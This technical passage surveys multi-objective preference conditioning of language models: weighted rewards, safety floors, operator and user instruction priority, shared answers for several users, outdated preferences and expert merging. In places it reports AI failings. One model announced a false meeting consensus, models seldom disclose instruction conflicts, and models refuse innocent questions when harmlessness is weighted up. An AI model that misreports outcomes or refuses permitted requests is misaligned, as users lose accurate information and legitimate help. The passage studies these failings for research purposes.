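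### Why a weight is not a guarantee

With 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, one extra point of helpfulness offsets a loss of four points of harmlessness. Training therefore rewards the model for giving a harmful answer if the answer is helpful enough.

A high weight on harmlessness makes harmful answers rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a safe answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness, a harmful answer scores 8 and 2, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness and $\beta = 1$, the weighted reward is 6.8 for the safe answer and 3.2 for the harmful one. The ideal policy still gives the harmful answer 2.7% of the time, or 0.25% with all the weight on harmlessness. Real models also deviate from the ideal policy because of training errors and mistakes by the reward models.

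Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights guide the outcome but cannot guarantee it. Karouzos and Aletras warn that users who lower the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful responses, and recommend that developers test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. The risk often falls on people other than those who set the weights, such as the employer and the business's customers in the examples above.

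### Floors in place of weights

Developers can instead maximise one objective while requiring minimum levels of the others. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, do this with a method called MOPO, which learns from existing comparisons. Let $p(y \succ y')$ be the probability that people prefer a new answer $y$ to an answer $y'$ from the dataset on the main objective, and $q_k(y \succ y')$ the same for another objective $k$. MOPO solves

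$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q_k(y \succ y')\big] \ge b_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

A floor of $b_k = 0.6$ for harmlessness means that the model's answers should beat the dataset's on harmlessness at least 60% of the time. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by

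$$\rho(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \bar q_k(y)}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the dataset's answers. Each $\lambda_k$ is a price that rises while objective $k$ is below its floor and falls, but never below zero, while it is above.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers. Answer A has a 0.8 chance of winning on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and answer B has the reverse. With $\tau = 0.5$ and no floor, rescaling raises A's probability to 0.77, and average harmlessness is only 0.34. To meet a harmlessness floor of 0.6, A's probability has to fall to one third, which requires $\lambda = 1.58$. Weights of 39% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness give the same result. Setting a floor therefore gives the weights needed to reach a chosen level, so nobody has to guess them. But a third of the answers are still A, because the floor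 applies to average harmlessness.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons and make a pessimistic estimate of each floored objective. MOPO does this by giving extra weight to the answers that do worst on it, because a small dataset can make a policy look safer than it is.
2. Raise or lower each $\lambda_k$ according to that estimate.
3. Compute $\rho$ for each answer.
4. Train the policy to imitate the answers, with each one counted in proportion to $\rho$.

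After a set number of steps, MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy and resets the floors to a fraction $\beta_k$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) of that policy's levels. Agnihotri and colleagues do this because suitable floors are unknown in advance. This is reasonable for finding good trade-offs but risky for safety. If the fraction were 0.9 and the policy dropped to its floor each time, a floor of 0.70 would fall to 0.41 after five resets. A developer who needs a real minimum should keep the floor fixed. The formula for $\rho$ also doesn't guarantee that the new probabilities sum to 1, and rescaling them changes the averages, so the floors are worth checking again on the finished model.

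The table shows normalised scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF. PARM steers a frozen model with a separate reward model that takes the user's preference weights as input.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.53, 0.51 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| PARM | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.41 |
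| MODPO | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 |

MOPO was clearly best on Zephyr, but PARM was slightly ahead on Mistral. The standard deviations over five runs were between 0.01 and 0.05, so some of the gaps are within the noise. With humour as a third objective on Zephyr, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

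These scores show that the model balances conflicting preferences well, but not that it reliably meets a minimum level for each one. A more direct test required answers to stay between a minimum and a maximum length. The average length was within the limits in every case, but individual answers could still have fallen outside them.

MOPO takes no preference from the user. Developers could combine it with user-set preferences by fixing a floor on harmlessness and letting users set the weights on everything else. The floor would have to hold separately at every preference setting, and each setting would need its own $\lambda$. Otherwise, safe answers to cautious users could offset harmful answers to everyone else.

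### Floors compared with limits on the weights

Restricting the weights is simpler. A developer might let users lower the weight on harmlessness to 30% but no further.

| Safeguard | What the developer fixes | When it applies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on weights | The lowest weight on harmlessness | At each request | The same weight gives safe answers to some prompts and harmful ones to others |
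| Floor in training | The average level of harmlessness | During training | Safe answers to easy prompts offset harmful answers to hard ones |
| Check on each answer | The lowest score an answer may have | After generation | The scorer misses some harm and blocks some good answers |

A developer can set limits on weights without retraining the model and can tighten them in minutes. But these limits only restrict the setting and don't guarantee a particular result. In the marketing example, a minimum weight of 50% would have ruled out the setting that produced the 7.8 and allowed the one that produced the 5.8.

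Floors control something closer to what developers care about, but only on average and only on prompts like those in training. A service that must never give certain kinds of answer also needs to check each answer, preferably with a scorer that wasn't used in training.

### What developers let users change

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

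The previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) distinguished rules that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that developers or users can. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the safety rule takes priority when a user asks for help making a weapon, but a user's request to be made fun of generally takes priority over the default against abuse. This division probably still applies, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help much with hard cases.

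Under rules like these, developers can safely let users set the weights on length, humour or formality. Harmlessness is harder, because a single reward covers both refusing to help with a weapon and adding a warning about hunting licences. It would make sense to split that reward into fixed rules for serious harm and an adjustable objective for caution about everything else. A user who finds warnings tiresome could then turn them off without affecting the fixed rules.

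In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave contradictory instructions to 14 open-weight models and collected almost 1.9 million replies. The instructions were simple but could not both be followed, such as two naming styles for the same data field, so a program could check which one the model had followed. They kept the wording fixed and changed only where each instruction appeared and who seemed to have sent it.

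An operator is the business that runs a service, and it usually gives its instructions in a system message. When an operator's instruction came first and conflicted with a later one, both families of Qwen models usually followed the later one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are trained to rank system and developer messages above the user's, followed the operator's instruction in most of the cases where they acted. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model tested followed the same text more often as a labelled user message than as a real system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

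Numbering the instructions by priority doesn't fully solve the problem. Reasoning before answering helped the Qwen models follow the priority order, but every model complied less than 95% of the time, even with only two levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a harder test with up to 12 levels. Each coding problem comes with 12 style instructions, which conflict 9.8 times on average, and a model passes only if its code works and follows every instruction that should take priority.

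An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a sentence such as "never go below 30% harmless" in the system message. The safer option is to have the program that receives the user's weights enforce the limit before passing them to the model. This works well for LambdaMix, where the weights never appear as text. If the weights are in the prompt, the model also needs training examples in which it ignores a conflicting preference typed into the request.

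### When the request contradicts the profile

If a user whose profile asks for short answers requests a thorough explanation, the model should usually follow the request, because it is newer and more specific. But if a user with a peanut allergy asks for a satay recipe, they may have forgotten that the dish contains peanuts, so the model should ask or offer a substitute. Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec has a subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to judge what a person wants.

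Training on the weighted reward doesn't teach the model to prioritize explicit requests. Ignoring a request lowers the helpfulness score, but that drop is multiplied by the weight on helpfulness. When the weight is low, the model can learn that following the request matters little. SteerLM's failure to tell jokes at low humour settings was a similar mistake.

Laddha and colleagues tested a related conflict between a user's instruction and a saved note from an earlier session. When both were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed whichever came first, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. The order and the message boundaries could thus determine whether an old preference overrode a new request. MAESTRO puts its preference before the request, so it would be worth testing for this problem, although its training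 may have changed how order affects it.

The models' replies also rarely mentioned a conflict to the user. Across all the tests with two conflicting instructions, a keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged. Developers could train on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer follows the request and includes a brief note that it departs from the saved preference. This would let users correct the model when it guesses wrong about which to follow.

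### Several people, one answer

A model conditioned on user profiles can give two people different summaries of the same report. But when people must share one answer, such as a meeting time, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences.

The most common rule is to maximise the average. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the users and values an answer at $U_g(y)$, averaging chooses the answer with the highest $\sum_g s_g U_g(y)$. The alternative is to choose the answer with the highest $\min_g U_g(y)$, which is the value to the worst-off group. Suppose 70% of a team prefer a brief announcement and 30% a detailed one:

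| Announcement | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Detailed | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 3 |

Averaging picks the brief version, and the worst-off rule picks the medium one. Averaging gives more total satisfaction but can leave the same minority badly served every time. The worst-off rule prevents this, but it can make most people much less satisfied to help a few slightly, and its result depends on how the groups are defined.

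Both rules also assume that different people's scores are comparable. If the minority lowered all its scores by 4, the worst-off rule would switch to the detailed version, while averaging would still choose the brief one. If the minority tripled its scores instead, averaging would choose the detailed version. People who know which rule is used can therefore gain by exaggerating their scores.

MAESTRO's focus on the worst-served preferences resembles the worst-off rule, but MAESTRO solves a different problem. It doesn't account for how many people, if any, hold those preferences, and each user still gets a separate answer.

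Conditioning makes either rule easy to apply once someone has chosen it. If everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same scores, the average of their weighted rewards equals the weighted reward under their average weights. A team in which 70% of members want $w = (0.9, 0.1)$ and 30% want $(0.1, 0.9)$ can therefore apply the averaging rule by entering $(0.66, 0.34)$. For the worst-off rule, the developer can generate answers at several settings, score each one under every member's weights, and keep the answer whose lowest score is highest. But conditioning doesn't determine whether team members should count equally, whether the manager should decide, or whether the people who will read the announcement should have a say.

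*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that maximises $\sum_i w_i U_i$, subject to rules about authority and access to information. $U_i$ is user $i$'s satisfaction, and $w_i$ is the priority that someone outside the model gives that user, so the weights apply to people rather than objectives. The paper's benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests whether models follow such rules, not whether the rules are fair.

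Conflict between users made models less accurate, even when the models were given the rules. In one test, simulated employees of different ranks sent requests, and the model had to decide which to accept and then carry out those it accepted. The table shows how often models carried out instructions correctly when requests were compatible and when they conflicted.

| Model | Compatible | Conflicting |
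|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

Finding a meeting time was harder. The best of the 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and success rates fell as groups got larger. Llama 3 70B, an older model, once announced a consensus although one participant had said they couldn't attend. Part of the difficulty may come from the chat format, which has only one role for "the user", so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into that role and mark who said what.

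Giving priority to senior staff made the answers easy to score, but Yang and colleagues say they are not recommending it. They argue that authority should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on factors such as ownership and consent, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. For a model conditioned on user profiles, this means recording whose profile it used for a shared answer and letting the other users see and challenge that choice.

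## When preferences or conditions change after training

Developers train a conditioned model with particular preference weights, objectives, reward models and prompts. Any of these can change once people use the model, and so can what users want. The easiest change to handle is a new preference weight that falls between two the model trained on. New objectives, new reward models and longer prompts are harder. Changes in what users want are the hardest, because users often don't mention them.

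### New weights

In the earlier test, MOC put unseen preference vectors in the right order. He and colleagues call this interpolation, because the training vectors include both extremes. The unseen weights were all close to trained ones, so the test does not support their further claim that MOC handles preferences that differ significantly from those in training.

The right order doesn't guarantee the right amount of change. In the earlier example of two responses that score (2, 0) and (0, 2), with $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal policy gives the first response 50% of the time at a weight of 0.5, 73% at 0.55 and 88% at 0.6. A model that gave it 51% or 87% of the time at 0.55 would still have the order right. A harder test would be to train only on weights from 0.2 to 0.8, then compare the model with specialists at weights 0 and 1.

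### New objectives

Lee and colleagues took a MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed its prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. They also did the reverse, and ran both tests on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Without further training, the models covered most of a Pareto front on the new pair, with a range four to five times the starting model's.

Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learned to follow a stated preference, whatever the objectives. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because both pairs of objectives include helpfulness. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness has learned to say less when the percentage for helpfulness is low. The humour classifier favours brief replies, so saying less might raise the humour score even if the word "humour" had no effect on the model.

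A further useful test would replace "humour" and its description with a made-up word. If the scores moved just as much, the model would be responding only to the percentage for helpfulness. It would also help to test two objectives that are both new, such as formality and reading difficulty.

Only a model that takes preferences as ordinary words can attempt to transfer to objectives outside its training. MOC's special tokens don't represent such objectives, and LambdaMix has no adapters for them.

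### New judges and longer prompts

Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO in the comparison where Rewards-in-Context did badly. They used held-out reward models to rescore answers that each method had already generated, and MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets.

On HH-RLHF, every method got worse on both objectives at the settings that favour harmlessness, because of the refusals of innocent questions described earlier. Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its questions are harmful and refusing them is right. The HH-RLHF result may be more useful to developers, because it shows that a user who raised the weight on harmlessness could get answers that a second judge considers both less harmless and less helpful.

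The evidence on longer prompts is weaker. MAESTRO's lead was widest on BeaverTails, whose prompts are longer than those of HH-RLHF. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt weakens the preference sentence's influence, and that training on the reward keeps the sentence effective. But the datasets differ in other ways, and MAESTRO had trained on BeaverTails prompts, so the result doesn't show what happens when prompts are longer than those in training.

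*ContextEcho* (2026) studies how models drift from an assigned persona during long coding sessions. A reminder of about 78 tokens kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its persona for at least 20 more turns. Unrelated text of the same shape was much less effective, so the content of the reminder mattered. The reminder restored the tone no better than stating the same instruction twice. Developers could likewise repeat the preference sentence near the latest request, although a model like MAESTRO might need training with the sentence there.

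### When the profile does not fit the request

Even an accurate user profile can be the wrong guide to a particular answer, because much of it may be irrelevant. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write rules for trimming profiles to suit each type of task. The program tried the rules on 20 examples, revised them over five rounds and kept the version that did best on separate examples. The trimmed profiles had 22.8% of the original tokens, yet average scores rose by 3.82 points, and results improved in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. However, in a check on one dataset, the trimmed profiles kept only 83.3% of the evidence needed for the answers.

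A valid preference can also be unsuitable in some situations. Someone who likes jokes may not want one in a message of condolence. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping the preference and the request fixed and changing only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not the other. The possible replies include one that departs from the preference and says so, and one that departs from it without saying so.

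Sometimes a profile contains clues to a preference but never mentions it. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-BENCH*, created 3,504 artificial people and 12,239 conversations to test this case. The benchmark has two tasks:

- The user describes a distressing event. The model has to infer the user's main personality trait from earlier chats about work and hobbies, choose a coping strategy that suits the trait, and write a supportive reply.
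- The model has to work out the user's job from the chats and judge whether the user's leisure activities match the interests typical of that job.

The table shows accuracy on 128 test profiles, averaged over six models for each method. The prompted models had 8 to 235 billion parameters, and the fine-tuned ones had 3 to 14 billion.

| Method | Right coping strategy | Job and interests |
|---|---|---|
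| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 18.4% | 60.8% |
| Retrieved passages | 22.7% | 55.7% |
| Summary of the history | 24.2% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% |

Nothing helped much with the coping strategies, and with so few test profiles, the differences in that column may be noise. Fine-tuning made the replies more like the reference answers but did not improve the choice of strategy. When Jiang and colleagues stated the preferred strategy explicitly in the history, the fine-tuned models got every answer right. When the history named the personality trait and the models only had to link it to a strategy, the two models tested scored 57% and 68%, so the main obstacle was linking the trait to the preference.

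It is less clear that a model should try to make this link. The strategy counted as right comes from a fixed table based on average differences between personality types, and two people with the same trait may want different help. Jiang and colleagues warn that such links should not override what users say directly. The result is a good reason to ask users what they want.

### Changing the preference during a conversation

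Suppose a user starts with 80% of the weight on helpfulness and switches to 80% on harmlessness after three answers. The program replaces the weights in the prompt or changes the adapter mixture, and the server reprocesses the conversation. The model then has to follow the new preference even though the conversation still contains three answers that followed the old one. None of the training methods described so far deliberately includes such conversations.

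Earlier answers probably make it harder for models to adapt to changes. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that when new instructions arrive during a conversation, models' final answers usually stay close to their previous response, whether or not it was right. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) finds that agents imitate their earlier actions more when the context is longer. One remedy in that paper is to cut old turns from the context. Another is to train with DPO on pairs of actions for the same situation, preferring the action produced with a short context over the one produced with a long context.

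Developers can measure how much of the old preference carries over. They need the average score on one objective in three kinds of conversation: $s_{\text{new}}$ when the new preference applied throughout, $s_{\text{old}}$ when the old one did, and $s_{\text{switch}}$ after a switch. Then

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{switch}}}{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}$$

If harmlessness averages 8 under the new preference, 3 under the old one and 6.5 after the switch, the carry-over is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 3), or 30%. A carry-over of zero means the model switched completely.

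To reduce carry-over from earlier preferences, developers could include mid-conversation preference changes in training. The program would generate the first answers under one preference, draw a second preference for the next answer, and score that answer only under the second. With GRPO, all responses in a group would also need to follow the same earlier conversation.

Besides old answers, habits from earlier training can also keep a model from following a preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as whether it explains its choices. For some settings, assistants that had correctly identified the user's preference followed it only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasons, but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

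### Stored preferences that go out of date

A user's life may change between conversations while the stored profile stays the same. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users, each with a six-month conversation history averaging about 163,000 tokens. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model later has to choose among five answers, one of which may suit her old preference.

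Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 25 models, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Every model did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. The outdated answer made up 29.2% of their errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly, so most of the errors must have had other causes.

A follow-up experiment is stronger evidence that models fail to update. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively, so the models had been failing to infer the change from conversations that implied it.

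On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history but only 42.2% with keyword search. The search rarely finds the conversation that revealed the change, because it has little in common with the later question. For example, a user might mention a new job and later ask whether it is better to be respected or liked.

When an event makes a stored preference doubtful, asking the user a short question is probably better than guessing the new preference. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences before and after events they had planned. Several preferences moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of events, and some of those moves may be ordinary variation in people's ratings. An assistant that rewrote a profile after every life event would usually be changing preferences that had stayed much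 the same. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) similarly reports that, in records of real users' activity, people kept returning to the same interest in 77% of the cases studied, and the interest faded in 13%.

Facts about the user go out of date too. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe someone who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. They wrote 400 such cases and asked about each in three ways. The best model without a special memory system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 55.2%. When asked directly whether an old fact still held, it was right 92% of the time if the new message concerned the same fact and 69% if the message affected that fact indirectly. When the request took the old fact for granted, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day", these figures fell to 30% and 14%.

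Memory systems often keep old and new facts side by side. When one system that Chao and colleagues examined compared outdated entries with new evidence, it marked only 3.3% of them for updating. As soon as new information arrives, their own prototype decides whether to keep an old entry, replace it, mark it as outdated or mark the matter as unknown. With GPT-4o mini, this raised accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on ordinary requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, the prototype scored only 32% and 43%.

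An outdated memory of a user's preferences can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA* (2026), when users' preferences completely reversed, a system that only added new entries to its memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a system with no memory. *TEPA* proposes a method that checks new preferences before relying on them and withdraws the old ones. This method succeeded 91.0% of the time overall.

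Numeric weights avoid part of this problem because when a user moves a slider, the new $w$ replaces the old one and leaves no contradictory entry. The setting can still be out of date, so it helps to show users its current value and when they last changed it.

### Learning from choices during use

A model can also track preferences by asking users to choose between answers. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, the Preference Pretrained Transformer. It is trained on sequences of choices from several groups of people, using the personalised DPO loss from earlier with the history of prompts and choices as the information about the user.

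After training, the parameters stay fixed and each turn has three steps:

1. The model reads the new prompt and the history, and generates two answers.
2. The user picks one.
3. The program adds the prompt and both answers to the history, with the choice marked.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated problem with three groups of users and four possible actions. The model's rewards rose over 15 turns. It did better than Personalized Soups, which trained a model for each group and searched 100 mixtures of them. It also did better for users with mixed preferences, although it had trained only on the three pure groups.

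This shows the idea can work, but the test was easy. Each group ranked the four actions in a fixed order, so the model mainly had to identify which of three orders applied. The test prompts also came from the training set, and no experiment used a language model.

Lau and colleagues' training has two gaps that matter for real conversations. Their original objective would reward the model for showing users informative pairs of answers. To make training practical, they replace the model's own histories with ones generated by the reference model, which removes that reward. Each training history also comes from a single group, so none shows a user changing their mind.

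The second gap could make the model very slow to adapt. Suppose there are two types of user, A and B, and each choice matches the user's type 80% of the time. After ten choices that all point to A, an ideal guesser who assumes that people never change needs ten opposite choices to return to 50–50. If the guesser allows a 5% chance of a change before every choice, two opposite choices are enough to make B more likely. Developers could teach the model to allow for change by including training histories in which the user's preference changes partway through.

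Several later methods develop the same idea. FSPO, described earlier, puts past choices in a language model's prompt, but it collects them in advance. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) extends learning from choices to multi-step tasks, where users can compare single actions or whole attempts. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a transformer to infer a person's reward from example choices, and analyses a simple one-layer version mathematically. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when a user's choices are only in the prompt, reward models make little use of which answer the user preferred. It therefore uses those choices to update a small set of user-specific parameters while the model is in use.

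With a model that takes numeric weights, the program could learn $w$ and leave the policy alone. Let $d$ be the chosen answer's scores minus the rejected answer's. After each choice, the program would compute

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w \cdot d)\big)\,d$$

and then adjust the weights so that they are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a user with equal weights picks an answer that is one point less helpful and two points more harmless. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights move to about (0.44, 0.56). The update has no fixed memory of early choices, so it can follow a change of mind, and users can see the result and correct it. The developer's limits on $w$ should still apply.

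### Tests before release and signs to watch for afterwards

Each kind of change needs its own test, because a model that handles new weights well may still cling to an old preference.

| Change | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Leave a range of weights out of a pilot run, then test on it | Scores well below those of a pilot trained on the full range |
| New objectives | Ask for two objectives outside training, then replace one name with a made-up word | The made-up word works just as well |
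| New judges | Score saved answers with reward models not used in training | A score falls as its weight rises |
| Longer prompts | Put 0, 2,000 and 20,000 tokens of unrelated conversation before the same requests | The span shrinks |
| A switch during a conversation | Change $w$ after one, three and ten answers | Carry-over grows with the number of answers |
| An unsuitable preference | Use the same request in two situations, as in *PairPref* | The preference guides both answers |
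| An outdated preference | Include one to five changes in a user's history | Answers follow an earlier version |

*EvoArena* (2026) provides a design for the last test, with chains of up to five changes to a preference. The dialogues in *When Context Changes* (2026) follow explicit update rules, so a program can identify which old version a wrong answer used. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has a guide for scoring whether an answer follows the newer preference. The test should also include preferences that haven't changed, because otherwise a system could pass by forgetting everything except the latest message.

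After release, developers can watch for these signs:

- More users restate a preference or change their weights immediately after an answer.
- More users delete stored preferences or turn personalisation off.
- The training reward models and the held-out ones increasingly disagree about recent answers.
- The span shrinks on a fixed set of prompts.

The tests are worth repeating whenever any model in the system changes, including the one that manages the memory. In *StaleBench* (2026), the current value came first for 58.7% of queries with a small memory model and 79.3% after a larger one replaced it.

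These signs are indirect, since people may also change the weights out of curiosity. A better check is to repeat the blind comparison suggested earlier with a small sample of willing users. If they increasingly prefer answers from a nearby setting, the stored preference is probably out of date.

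## Deciding between one conditioned model and several models

A conditioned model is one way to serve users with different preferences. Developers can also train separate models and pick one for each user, combine separate models on request, or steer a model that wasn't trained for this purpose.

### How the alternatives work

| Method | What developers train | What happens when a user states $w$ | Main constraint |
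|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | One model per preference vector | The program picks the nearest model | One run per setting |
| Portfolio | A few well-chosen specialists | The program picks the best of them | Users get presets |
| Rewarded Soups | One expert per objective | The program averages the experts' parameters | Experts need the same architecture and starting model |
| Bone Soups | One expert per mixture of rewards | The same, with adjusted coefficients | Results depend on the mixtures |
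| HoE | Experts, then a router | The router mixes experts | An extra training stage |
| Multi-objective decoding (MOD) | One expert per objective | The program mixes the experts' predictions for each token | Every expert runs at every token |
| MATO | Nothing | The program mixes one model's predictions under several prompts | Access to token probabilities |
| Prompting | Nothing | The model reads the preference | Weak control over numbers |

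Rewarded Soups (2023) uses the average $\theta(w) = \sum_m w_m \theta^{(m)}$, where $\theta^{(m)}$ are the parameters of the expert for objective $m$. CLP averages its copies in the same way but trains them together. Rewarded Soups trains its experts separately and does not test their averages during training.

Bone Soups trains its experts on mixtures instead. Lee and colleagues tested it with 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures. If the program picks coefficients that make the experts' mixture weights average to the requested weights, a user with $w = (0.6, 0.4)$ gets 75% of the first expert and 25% of the second. For $w = (1, 0)$, the coefficients are 1.75 and −0.75, so the merged model is an extrapolation beyond the two experts.

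HoE (hierarchical experts) routes among adapters. Karouzos and Aletras adapted it by training one adapter for each of two objectives, merging them into a third, and training a router that combines two of the three.

MOD (Shi et al., 2024) raises each expert's next-token probabilities to the power of that expert's weight, then multiplies the results. The experts must share a vocabulary but can differ in architecture.

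MATO does something similar with a single untrained model. For each token, it takes five steps:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities with no stated preference, with all the preferences together, and with each preference alone.
2. Estimate how well the answer so far serves each preference. This estimate, $\hat R_k$, adds up how much more likely the prompt for preference $k$ made the tokens already written.
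3. Shift weight towards neglected preferences: $w_k^* \propto w_k\, e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}$.
4. Multiply the single-preference predictions, using the weights $w^*$, and the prediction for all the preferences together. Then push the result further from the model's unprompted behaviour over 80 small updates.
5. Sample the token.

Step 3 can override the user's stated weights. With $\tau = 1$ and estimates of 2 and 0, it changes weights of (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.35, 0.65). This suits someone who wants every preference respected, but not someone who really cares four times as much about the first.

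### When separately trained experts can be combined

As the derivation of PRISM showed, multiplying each objective's ideal policy, raised to the power of its weight, gives the ideal policy for $w$. Real experts are never ideal, so Wang and colleagues worked out how much their errors matter. If each of two experts falls short of its own best result by at most $\varepsilon$, the mixture falls short by at most a constant times

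$$\left(w_1 C_1^{\,w_2} + w_2 C_2^{\,w_1} + \frac{1}{p_{\min}^2}\right)\varepsilon$$

$C_1$ is the largest ratio of the first expert's probability for a response to the second's, and $C_2$ is the largest ratio of the second's to the first's. $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that either expert gives to any response that matters. Combining experts is therefore near-optimal when both give reasonable probability to the same responses, but there is no such guarantee when they don't.

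The bound is too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. If each token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.5, the whole answer has probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the last term is about $10^{60}$. The bound also covers mixed predictions, and Wang and colleagues extend it to merged parameters only by analogy.

Their counterexample uses the three responses from the first section: A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and the balanced response scores (0.75, 0.75). Without a KL penalty, one expert always gives A and the other always gives B. At equal weights the balanced response is best, with a weighted reward of 0.75, but neither expert gives it, so no mixture of their predictions can produce it. Tossing a coin between A and B earns only 0.5. When Wang and colleagues ran this problem, CLP found the best policy but Rewarded Soups did not. CLP generates answers at intermediate weights during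 training, so it can learn a response that isn't the best one when all the weight is on a single reward.

A KL penalty changes the result. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, each ideal expert gives the balanced response 7.6% of the time. Mixing the two equally raises this to 86%, matching the ideal policy exactly. At $\beta = 0.02$, each ideal expert gives the balanced response about four times in a million and the opposite extreme about twice in $10^{22}$. Mixing still works in theory, but if a small training error leaves each expert with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the opposite extreme, the mixture picks the balanced response only 0.2% of the time. The same error barely changes either expert's own score. The risk is greatest when a light penalty lets the experts diverge widely.

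This fits the weaker results of Rewarded Soups at intermediate weights in the earlier summarisation tests. In the comparison judged by Gemini, full CLP's win rate was 4.9 points higher than that of Rewarded Soups, the attention-only version's was 9.5 points higher, and the last-layer version's was 3.1 points lower. Extra training doesn't explain CLP's lead, because Wang and colleagues trained every method for the same total number of steps.

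### What each method costs

Lee and colleagues measured GPU-hours for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Karouzos and Aletras counted the completions, or responses, that Qwen3.5-9B generated during training.

| Study | Method | Training runs | Cost | Preferences served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 GPU-hours | Any |
| | Rewarded Soups | 2 | 18.53 GPU-hours | Any |
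| | Bone Soups | 2 | At least 18.78 GPU-hours | Any |
| | Specialists | 11 | 101.94 GPU-hours | 11 |
| Karouzos and Aletras | LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 completions | Any |
| | Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 completions | Any |
| | HoE | 3 | 96,000 completions | Any |
| | Specialists | 5 | 160,000 completions | 5 |

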